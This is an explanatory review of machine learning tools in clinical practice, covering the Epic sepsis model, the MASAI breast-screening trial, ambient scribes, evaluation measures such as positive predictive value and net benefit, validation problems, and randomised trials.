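# Machine learning in clinical practice: the ethical and practical concerns clinicians raise

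## Background: the tools, the basic measures and the clinicians' literature

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. In medicine the examples are mostly records of past patients, including their blood results, scans, notes and what happened to them. The resulting program, called a model, turns information about a new patient into an output such as a risk score, a label on an image or a paragraph of text. Clinicians, meaning the doctors, nurses and allied professionals who treat patients directly, usually work with a model as part of a tool, which also includes the screen, the alerts and the way the model fits into the working day.

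Since about 2016, clinicians and the people who study their work have debated what using machine learning tools requires of clinicians at the bedside. They argue about practical matters, such as whether a tool works on a particular ward and whether anyone has time for its alerts, and about ethical ones, such as fairness, candour with patients and who is responsible for mistakes. The debate is easier to follow with particular tools in mind, because a concern that is serious for one may be irrelevant to another.

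### Three kinds of tool

Sepsis is organ failure triggered by an infection, and hospitals want early warning of it because delayed treatment leads to more deaths. Epic Systems, an American company whose software holds patient records, supplies a sepsis prediction model. Every fifteen minutes, the model gives each adult in the hospital a score from 0 to 100 based on age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, medication and other data. When the score passes a threshold, the tool alerts the staff. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 731 hospitals were running the second version of the model and more than 100 health care organisations were still running the first. The first version uses one fixed formula everywhere, while hospitals can retrain the second on their own past patients.

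Other tools read medical images. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists, doctors who specialise in interpreting scans, ordinarily read every mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the MASAI trial, in which software marked suspicious findings on the image and gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 105,934 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or to standard double reading. The software reduced radiologists' reading load by 44%, and at least one radiologist still read every examination.

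The newest tools generate text. An ambient scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note, which the clinician corrects and signs. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists describe using one in their clinic. They looked at their patients more, and documentation time per visit fell by about 30%. The software also turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and once drafted advice to continue chemotherapy after a patient talked about a history of cancer. Errors in drafts are common. The review *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites one study that found at least one error in 70% of draft notes, and another in which the products omitted or got wrong about a quarter of the key clinical elements.

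Other language models answer physicians' clinical questions with summaries of the evidence. The best-known service in the United States is OpenEvidence, which licenses content from medical journals, is free for physicians and makes money from drug and device advertising.

### The basic measures

Researchers have a settled vocabulary for grading scores and image labels. They grade written text by counting errors and omissions, but they have no agreed way to do it.

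Somebody has to choose a threshold for a risk score, above which the tool raises an alert or labels a case positive. Every patient then falls into one of four groups: ill and flagged, ill and missed, well and flagged, or well and not flagged. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients whom the tool flags, and *specificity* is the share of well patients whom it doesn't. Both measures group patients by whether they are ill, which the clinician doesn't yet know. A clinician who sees an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, measures this.

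The proportion of flagged patients who are actually ill depends on how common the illness is. Among 1,000 patients of whom 5% are ill, a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would flag 135, of whom 40 (30%) would be ill. On a ward where 1% are ill, the same tool would flag 107 of every 1,000 patients, of whom 8 (7%) would be ill.

| Per 1,000 patients | 5% ill | 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
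| Ill patients | 50 | 10 |
| Ill and flagged (true alarms) | 40 | 8 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 2 |
| Well and flagged (false alarms) | 95 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 40 of 135, about 30% | 8 of 107, about 7% |

The model is the same in both columns. An ill patient is eight times as likely to set off the alert as a well one (80% against 10%), so an alert multiplies the odds of illness by eight on either ward. The odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19 on the first ward and from 1:99 to 8:99 on the second, where illness is still far from likely.

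In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second Epic sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits in a Boston health system without showing clinicians the scores. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of the visits. At a threshold of 9, the model identified 82% of the sepsis cases and also flagged 19% of the visits without sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 11%, so staff would have had to assess about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

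Breast cancer is rarer still among women who come for screening, and screening is acceptable only because the specificity is so much higher. In MASAI it was 98.5% both with and without the software, so about 15 healthy women were recalled for every 1,000 screened. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women screened in the software group. Roughly three in ten recalled women therefore had cancer, about the same as in the first column of the table, though the disease was several times rarer. At a specificity of 90%, the programme would have recalled about 100 healthy women for every six cancers found.

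Sensitivity took longer to establish, because nobody knows at screening which cancers the radiologists have missed. The MASAI researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening round and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the control group, a difference that could be chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without. These figures describe radiologists working with a tool, whereas the sepsis figures describe a model on its own.

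A lower threshold catches more patients who are ill but also flags more who are well. The right threshold differs between sites. To reach 60% sensitivity, Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A software update can change it too. MASAI's rule was two readers for a score of 10 and one for anything lower. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective comparison, the older software gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found and a newer version gave it to 93.5%, so the same rule would sort the same women differently after an upgrade.

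Researchers use the *area under the curve*, or AUC, to compare models without choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen well one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Developers quote it more than any other measure, but it is a poor guide to how likely an alert is to be correct. Among the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, and a positive predictive value of 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUC, 0.85, but a higher positive predictive value, 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of such models, therefore asks for sensitivity and positive predictive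 value at the thresholds that clinicians would use.

Even the positive predictive value depends on what researchers count. At Michigan, it was 13% when Wong and colleagues counted hospital stays and asked whether a patient who triggered an alert developed sepsis at any point in the stay. It was 2% when they counted individual scores and asked whether sepsis followed within four hours.

The remaining measure is *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20% have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave its AUC unchanged but make the predicted risks too low. Clinicians can easily mistake a score for a probability. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 on the Epic model does not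 mean a 60% risk of sepsis, even though the scale from 0 to 100 makes it look like a percentage.

All of these figures also depend on who is counted as ill. Dutta and colleagues evaluated the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Even a good result on any of these measures doesn't establish that the tool improves patients' outcomes.

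### How many clinicians use these tools

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US physicians, surveyed 1,692 of them between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives the share of physicians who now use AI professionally as over 80%. In the full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 81% is the share with "any awareness or use". This combines the 72% who had at least one of 17 listed uses in their practice with the 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered. Physicians who were unsure may not be users, so 72%, based on the 1,342 who answered the question, is the better figure. The comparable share in 2023 was 38%, so use has nearly doubled.

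Most of this use is for paperwork or looking up research. Some 39% used AI summaries of medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. About 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it to summarise charts. Only 17% used it for assistive diagnosis, the use that dominates the ethical literature, up from 12%. The survey probably understates the reach of risk scores, because a sepsis model can run in the background of the patient record system without physicians thinking of it as a tool they have adopted.

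Most physicians in the survey (76%) thought AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients, but 40% said they were equally excited and concerned about it. Proof of safety and efficacy would help 88% of them adopt it, and assurances about data privacy would help 86%. Most (85%) wanted a say in whether their practice adopts a tool.

OpenEvidence told NBC News that about 650,000 American physicians, roughly two-thirds of the profession, use its service to help decide on treatment, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). This is much higher than the AMA's 39%, but the AMA survey came a few months earlier and asked what physicians had made part of their practice, while the company may be counting anyone who consults the service at all. Occasional use seems to be the norm. Bagla et al. (2026) surveyed hospitalists, doctors who look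 after inpatients, and found that two-thirds had taken up AI without any oversight from their institution. Most of them used it in fewer than a quarter of their encounters.

### What clinicians have written, and the dispute of 2017

The literature on clinicians' concerns includes viewpoint articles, interviews and surveys, which support different kinds of claim. Many of the best-known texts are viewpoint articles, which are short signed opinions in medical journals. A good one describes how harm could occur and gives a case where it did, or nearly did. It cannot show how often that happens, because the writers chose the case. Interviews, usually with a few dozen people, reveal their reasons and worries that the researchers had not thought to ask about. Surveys give proportions, but only for the questions the researchers framed.

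Professional and advisory bodies also publish positions, which are useful mainly as evidence of what those organisations will publicly endorse. The European cancer panel, for instance, took MASAI as confirmation that AI-supported reading should be part of future screening. The US National Academy of Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2022) treats unmet expectations as a greater near-term risk than serious unintended harm.

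There are fewer experiments on the ethical questions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 empirical studies of people and AI working together. Most reported benefits, usually on short-term measures of a single task. Accountability and patient safety came up often, but researchers seldom tested them. Of the 140 studies, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation and 11 concerned documentation and administration, nearly the reverse of what physicians told the AMA they use AI for.

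Later writers keep coming back to *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine* (2017), a two-page viewpoint in *JAMA*. Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini, an informatics researcher and two physicians in Italy, worried that reliance on these systems would erode physicians' skills. They cited a study of 50 mammogram readers in which the more discriminating readers lost 14% of their sensitivity on difficult images that a computer had marked. In another study, 30 medical residents' accuracy in reading electrocardiograms fell from 57% to 48% when the computer's annotation was wrong.

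Cabitza and colleagues also worried about what a model leaves out. Doctors often disagree about what a finding is, but a model trained on their labels treats the labels as fact. A model also learns only from what the record contains. They gave the example of models trained on data from 14,199 patients to predict death from pneumonia, in which asthma appeared to *lower* the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often (5.4%, against 11.3% of the others), but the hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, which protected them. A physician who used the prediction to decide whom to treat at home would have sent away some of the patients in most danger. The researchers caught the error because one of their models had rules that a person could read. The more opaque models did not allow that check, and Cabitza and colleagues feared that a race for accuracy would favour opaque models.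 They wanted regulators to ask for proof of better outcomes than usual care, not just performance figures.

McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues, who worked at the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and the consultancy Evidera, replied within two months in *Unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine?* (2017). They agreed that the concerns were justified but argued that the faults came from poor study design and loose analysis, which can spoil any method. They noted that the loss of sensitivity in the mammogram study affected 6 of the 50 readers, that the software was old, and that 44 of the 50 readers improved on easier cancers. In the electrocardiogram study, the residents were more accurate overall with the computer than without it. On the asthma problem, they pointed out that analysts can find out which inputs affect a neural network's output and in which direction.

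McDonald and colleagues have the stronger argument about the experiments. The two studies support narrower conclusions than the original viewpoint suggests: wrong advice makes clinicians more likely to err, and the strongest readers may do somewhat worse where weaker ones improve. Neither study followed clinicians over time, so neither can show that anyone lost a skill.

The asthma case is harder to blame on poor design. The records were accurate, and patients with asthma did die less often under the care they were getting, so a bigger and cleaner study of the same hospitals would have found the same thing. Catching such an error takes a person who knows how the ward treats asthma and looks at what the model has learned. McDonald and colleagues say much the same when they recommend pairing machine learning with clinical expertise. The disagreement is therefore about whether anybody will look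 in practice, and a method for interpreting a neural network does not settle that. Knowing that older statistical tools had the same fault does not much help a clinician whose hospital has just installed this one. *Benefits and Risks of Machine Learning Decision Support System*, a letter to *JAMA* by Licitra, Trama and Hosni (2017), was more conciliatory and treated the unintended consequences as a reason to develop better methods.

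Char, Shah and Magnus (2018) widened the argument in *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They began with bias, noting that risk estimates from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, had been both too high and too low for nonwhite populations, and that a model can turn current practice into a self-fulfilling prediction. They then turned to motive, warning that a developer could design a clinical system to steer clinicians, without their knowledge, towards actions that improve a hospital's quality ratings but not its care, or towards drugs and tests in which the developer has a stake. As a precedent, they cited Volkswagen's software, which cut a car's emissions only while regulators were testing it.

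A careful trial can confirm that a tool does what its builders intended, but the concern here is the intention itself. OpenEvidence's dependence on drug and device advertising is close to the arrangement that Char and colleagues worried about. But being paid to show advertisements next to answers does not by itself establish that the answers favor the advertisers.

Char and colleagues were also concerned about the authority these tools might gain. Clinicians increasingly work in shifts, and fewer of them follow an illness from first symptoms to final outcome. What the paper calls the "collective medical mind" is moving from individual experience into the published literature and hospital data, and a tool that draws on those sources may acquire an authority that nobody meant to give it. This complicates a physician's fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. The duty was simple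 enough when one doctor owed it to one patient, but Char and colleagues found it unclear who is party to it when a health system and its software are also involved. Confidentiality becomes awkward too, because a physician can keep a secret by leaving it out of the record, but a patient whose data are missing cannot benefit from models that learn from records. Little of this could be measured in 2018, but the growth of research summaries to 39% of physicians at least suggests that the paper was right about the shift in where clinicians look for medical knowledge.

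### What interviews have added

The viewpoints assumed that a tool existed and discussed how it would affect practice. When researchers put open questions to clinicians, many raised an earlier issue, the choice of which problems to work on. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Physicians’ and Machine Learning Researchers’ Perspectives on Ethical Issues*, interviewed 11 physicians and 10 machine learning researchers from American universities between November 2020 and April 2021. Eighteen of the 21 talked about the choice of problem, though no question had asked about it. They doubted that some projects needed machine learning at all, and they complained that academic careers reward publishing an algorithm more than getting one to work in a clinic. One physician described being drawn to the technology simply because it was interesting. The complaint carries some weight because people with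 an interest in the field might have been expected to defend it, but 21 people from a handful of universities cannot show how widespread it is.

Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, spoke to 40 staff in one English National Health Service (NHS) trust. Twenty-eight thought clinicians should bear the main responsibility for outcomes, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share it, so some evidently held both views. The most useful findings concern local problems that a general essay would miss. Staff reported that voice-based triage tools flagged too few patients with strong regional accents, and that logs of AI recommendations did not feed into the trust's process for investigating serious incidents.

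The study by Nouis and colleagues should be read with caution, and its quotations are more useful than its counts. Of the 28 participants it classes as clinicians, 17 worked in laboratories, and only six were doctors and two were nurses. Some percentages also do not fit the sample of 40. For example, 16 participants are reported as 66.7%, which would be correct for a group of 24.

Reviewers have begun to pool interview studies by field. In mental health, for example, *Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI* ranks the lack of data privacy rules as clinicians' top concern, ahead of doubts about accuracy. This makes sense because the records include what patients say in therapy. But interviews lag behind the tools. Kim and colleagues finished theirs before ChatGPT existed, and *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, published in 2026,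 covers studies only up to February 2024, before most of the growth in evidence summaries that the AMA recorded.

Interviewees may also have different tools in mind when they hear "AI". About a third of the tools mentioned in the NHS interviews were operational, such as dashboards for managing beds, and opinions about those are weak evidence about a model that reads scans. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, avoided this problem by asking 11 cardiologists and 20 patients about a single algorithm for ruling out coronary artery disease, and under what conditions they would trust its result.

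## What validation shows and what it leaves open

A hospital that tells its staff a model is "validated" could mean four things. The model may have predicted well on records that its developers set aside while building it. It may have predicted well on patients from another hospital or a later year. It may be predicting well on the hospital's current patients. Or patients may be doing better because clinicians use the tool. Each claim needs a different kind of study, and some models have passed one kind and then failed the next.

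### From the developers' records to a particular ward

The easiest test is internal validation, in which developers split their data, often at random, build the model on one part and test it on the rest. This catches a model that has memorised individual patients instead of learning a pattern. It can't catch a model that has learned something peculiar to the hospital, because the set-aside patients went through the same hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for finding hip fractures, built from a set of 17,587 X-rays, that had an AUC of 0.78 on the set-aside images. When the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52,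 barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from how the hospital handled the patient, such as which machine took the X-ray.

External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place or period, and performance often falls. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease in which the median AUC was 0.76 on the developers' data and 0.64 on new patients. About a third of that drop was due to the new patients rather than the models. They came from clinical trials, which tend to enrol people who resemble each other, and similar people are harder to rank by risk.

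A good result at one outside hospital doesn't guarantee a good one at the next. Researchers tested a model for predicting death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, about 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, but the results varied so much that the researchers expected the figure at a new site to fall anywhere from 23 to 189. Clinicians there could not have known beforehand whether the model would overstate the risk of death, perhaps fourfold, or understate it, perhaps by almost half.

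Patients vary, and so does the way clinicians record their data. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormone therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% across the 40 clinicians who examined them. The clinicians with high figures had asked about it more thoroughly. A model that uses hormone therapy as an input could therefore give the same woman different risk estimates depending on who took her history.

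Van Calster and colleagues conclude that nobody should call a model "externally valid", because each study covers one place at one time, though they grant that good results from tens of varied settings would be reassuring. They advise hospitals to test a model on their own patients before using it, consider measuring its performance over time, and update it when its predictions drift. The local result matters most to the person who receives the alerts, but it goes out of date.

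### Failures that look like ordinary output

A broken blood pressure cuff usually gives an absurd reading or none, but a model can keep producing plausible numbers for cases it can't handle. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) describe the resulting hazards for the people who run safety in hospitals. They sorted the hazards by how soon they expected each to matter, and the short-term ones concern the kind of models clinicians already use.

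Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the patients it is used on. One example is a model that read optical coherence tomography, a scan showing the layers of the retina. It worked well on scans from one machine and poorly on scans from another, although nothing about the eyes had changed. The developers had to add a step that put each machine's scans into a common form before the model saw them. They checked the model on both machines, so a clinic that bought a third make of scanner would need to check it again.

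The shift can also happen slowly, without any change in equipment to alert staff. Davis and colleagues built several models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, using data from patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003. They then tested the models on each later year's patients up to 2012. Challen and colleagues report that false positives rose as the condition became less common. According to Van Calster and colleagues, incidence fell from 7.7% to 6.2% and the models increasingly overestimated risk. A hospital might miss this because the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed at about 0.75 throughout.

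EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk was 5.6% in 2001, at the start of the study, when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, so a surgeon who quoted the score to a patient would have overstated the risk almost threefold on average. Here too the AUC showed no steady decline, and checking only the AUC would have missed the problem.

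The next hazard is silent failure, which Challen and colleagues call an "unsafe failure mode". A model makes a prediction without enough information, and nothing on the screen warns the clinician. Their example is a tool that reports a low risk of disease when some of the relevant data are missing. They recommend that the model give no prediction in such cases.

The second Epic sepsis model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that period. Following this advice, Wong and colleagues had to leave out between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at each of their four health systems, because those patients already had sepsis before the model's scores became reliable. Disregarding an unreliable score is safer than showing it, but only if staff understand that a missing score means the risk is unknown. A busy nurse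 may well take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient doesn't have sepsis.

Challen and colleagues also list opacity, which makes the other hazards harder to spot, and insensitivity to impact, meaning that developers usually train a model to be right as often as possible, as if all mistakes were equally bad. Their example is a comparison of a skin-lesion model with dermatologists. The dermatologists over-diagnosed melanoma because they would rather remove a harmless mole than leave a cancer. Most patients would want that caution, but it lowered the dermatologists' measured accuracy. Challen adds in a later essay, *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that the model beat the clinicians across the range of skin conditions but missed more of the malignant ones.

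### Weighing a missed case against a false alarm

Statisticians have a way to put the cost of errors into the arithmetic. It begins with a question for the clinician: how likely would the illness have to be before you would act? The answer, *p*, is the action threshold. It is a judgement about patients, and it should not be confused with the score at which a tool raises an alert. A clinician who would act at a 10% risk is willing to act on nine well patients for the sake of one ill one. If *n* is the number of patients, TP the number who are ill and flagged, and FP the number who are well and flagged, then:

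net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

The fraction p/(1 − p), where p is the action threshold, is the weight given to a false alarm relative to a case found. At a threshold of 10% it is one ninth, so nine false alarms cancel out one case found.

In the background section's example of 1,000 patients on a ward where 5% are ill, the tool flags 40 who are ill and 95 who are well. At an action threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.095 × 1/9, or about +0.029, which is equivalent to finding 29 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. At a threshold of 30%, each false alarm counts for three sevenths of a case, and the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.095 × 3/7, or about −0.001. Ignoring the tool would then be slightly better than using it, even though the model and its accuracy are the same.

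| Action threshold | Net benefit where 5% are ill | Net benefit where 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.035 | +0.003 |
| 10% | +0.029 | −0.003 |
| 30% | −0.001 | −0.034 |

The table follows a simple rule. Rearranging the formula shows that net benefit is above zero exactly when the positive predictive value is higher than the action threshold. The positive predictive value was about 30% on the first ward and 7% on the second, which is why a 10% action threshold makes the tool worthwhile on one and harmful on the other. (There is a lower limit too. On the first ward, a clinician who would act at a risk of 1% does better to act on everybody, because the tool misses ten ill patients.)

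The right threshold for an alert depends on the action it triggers. If a sepsis alert prompts a nurse to take another set of observations, a threshold of 5% may be high enough. If it leads straight to strong antibiotics or a bed in intensive care, few clinicians would accept the number of false alarms that threshold produces. The same tool can therefore work well in one hospital and badly in another simply because they attach different actions to its alerts. A vendor who reports only accuracy leaves out much of what a hospital needs to know.

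Dutta and colleagues calculated net benefit for the second Epic sepsis model over a range of action thresholds. It was higher under two of their three definitions of sepsis than under the third. This is useful evidence about a local model, but net benefit is a forecast that assumes staff act on every alert and that acting helps. It also compares the tool with doing nothing, whereas clinicians on a ward would have found many of the ill patients without it.

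### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, is the standard example of a tool that hundreds of hospitals adopted before anyone outside the company had tested it properly. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

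Researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. It covered 38,455 stays in the university's own hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The AUC was 0.63 when the researchers excluded scores from after a clinician had started to treat the patient. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

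In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between the two AUCs to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at about the time they recognise it. Singh didn't accuse Epic of miscalculating, and its figures were accurate for the question it had asked, but such a prediction is of little use to a doctor who has just recognised the sepsis herself.

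Of the study's 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time. These are the patients for whom an alert might have made a difference. The model sent alerts on nearly 7,000 hospital stays, of which 12% involved sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that staff who reassessed patients at every high score would have needed 109 reassessments to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

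Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses on the wards. That is a fair point about the number of alerts, since hospitals choose their own thresholds. But with a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more cases than the 67% it already did, and its AUC would have stayed the same because the AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

Michigan's result came from one health system, and by Van Calster's argument it too held only for a particular place and time. Later tests supported this. The 2026 preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external validations of the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, or from worse than chance to as good as Epic had claimed. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on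 hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, where a warning would be most useful. Epic's other prediction tools, including those for deterioration and readmission, have a similar record. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found lower and more variable AUCs in outside studies than in the company's own reports.

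The second version, which Epic released in 2022, is better. Wong and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2021 study, ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92, and the second did better on every measure at every site. This time the outside results matched what Epic had reported. The second version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only the time before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for suspected sepsis). It detected the cases it caught a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians did.

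In Boston, Dutta and colleagues got a less favorable result on a similar question. When they kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC under the definition the model was trained on fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Using the first blood culture or antibiotic order as the cutoff instead made no difference. The model did best in the emergency department, with an AUC of 0.90 for sepsis within eight hours, and worst in intensive care, with 0.76. The preprint on patient-level and prediction-level evaluation found an AUC of 0.86 when it counted patients and 0.62 when it counted individual scores, which is closer to the situation of a nurse looking at one score.

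So the second version has a good claim to external validity and, at the hospitals that have checked, to local validity. Nobody in these studies measured whether fewer patients die. Wong and colleagues point out that they could not tell, because they observed the model after it went live and had no comparison group without alerts.

### What randomised trials have found

Randomised trials directly test whether a tool has clinical benefit by assigning patients at random to care with or without it.

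MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, is the best-known success. It mainly tested whether women would have more interval cancers if software took over some of the radiologists' reading. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance that the software would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower with the software, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it passed narrowly. Lund University's headline claimed "fewer missed cancer cases", but the trial did not rule out an increase.

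In the MASAI trial, software-supported screening detected 29% more cancers. The rate in that group was 6.4 per 1,000 women, which implies a control rate of about 5 and roughly 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some would presumably have appeared at the next screening, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have affected the woman's health. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell these groups apart. The trial does show that radiologists can do much less reading without women being noticeably worse off, which is a real benefit in a country short of breast radiologists.

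A newer Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, tied the software's output to an extra examination. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on women whose mammograms were negative but whom a model rated as high risk. Those who also had an MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure", the trial's measure of cancers found too late, that was more than five times lower. This large effect is evidence for giving MRI to the women this model selects. It can't show that the model selects them better than another method would, because the model had rated every woman in the comparison as high risk.

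The LungIMPACT trial, which Woznitza, Smith and colleagues report in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested software that moved suspicious chest X-rays to the top of the radiologist's list. It covered 93,326 X-rays that general practitioners had requested at five English NHS trusts. According to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the median wait for a CT scan was the same in both groups. The 558 patients found to have lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for the diagnosis with the software and 46 without, a difference that could be chance. Treatment did not start sooner, and the cancers were no less advanced.

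The reason is that thirteen hours is about 1% of 46 days. Patient Safety Learning's *AI found to not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* attributes the delays to later waits for CT scans, clinic appointments and follow-up, and UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the study, stresses that the trial did not change that pathway. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* quotes the researchers as advising hospitals in this setting not to use the software to reorder the list.

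A trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4o with clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do. The model checked the notes of half the officers as they typed and flagged concerns. epocrates reports that reviewers who didn't know which group a note came from judged the notes more complete, the diagnoses more appropriate and the treatment plans sounder with the tool. But among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of those seen with the tool and 2.0% of those seen without it.

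One of the researchers, quoted by NIHR Birmingham BRC, gave the most likely explanation, which is that many patients in primary care have illnesses that get better by themselves. Better reasoning can't improve much on that. With about one treatment in fifty failing, chance alone could also produce a gap of half a percentage point in either direction, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement. A 14-day measure would also miss some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credits the tool with prompting her to pick up a baby's heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed. The trial's result is compatible with her account, but it means that the better notes can't be taken as proof of healthier patients.

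Randomised and interventional evaluations are still rare. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, searched five databases, found 43,394 records and kept 275, of which 169 were reviews. Of the other 106, 16 were randomised or interventional evaluations, and only 15 had recorded external or multicentre validation.

Randomised trials are probably rarer in the whole literature than 16 in 106 suggests, and external validations more common than 15 in 106, because one selection rule favoured studies that mentioned prospective or randomised evaluation over those that mentioned only external validation. Automatic rules had also set aside 16,041 records before anyone read their abstracts. There is a shortage of trials, but its exact size is unknown.

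Xu and colleagues also cite reviews of randomised trials of machine learning, which found that many were too small and measured something other than patients' health. LungIMPACT shows why the choice of measure matters, because it would have been judged a success if its main measure had been the time to a radiologist's report.

In their review, tools showed benefit when a clinician could act on the output immediately, such as a mark on the screen over a possible polyp during a colonoscopy, or a warning to an anaesthetist that blood pressure is about to fall. Sepsis alerts, which several people have to interpret and pass on, have had mixed results. ScreenTrustMRI and LungIMPACT fit the same pattern.

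### Does every tool need a trial?

Challen cites a principle from GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, that a test is not worth using unless it improves the outcomes patients care about, however accurate it is. On this view, every tool should go through a randomised trial. The evidence above gives this view a good deal of support, since the chest X-ray software was faster and the Kenyan notes were better, but neither led to better outcomes for patients.

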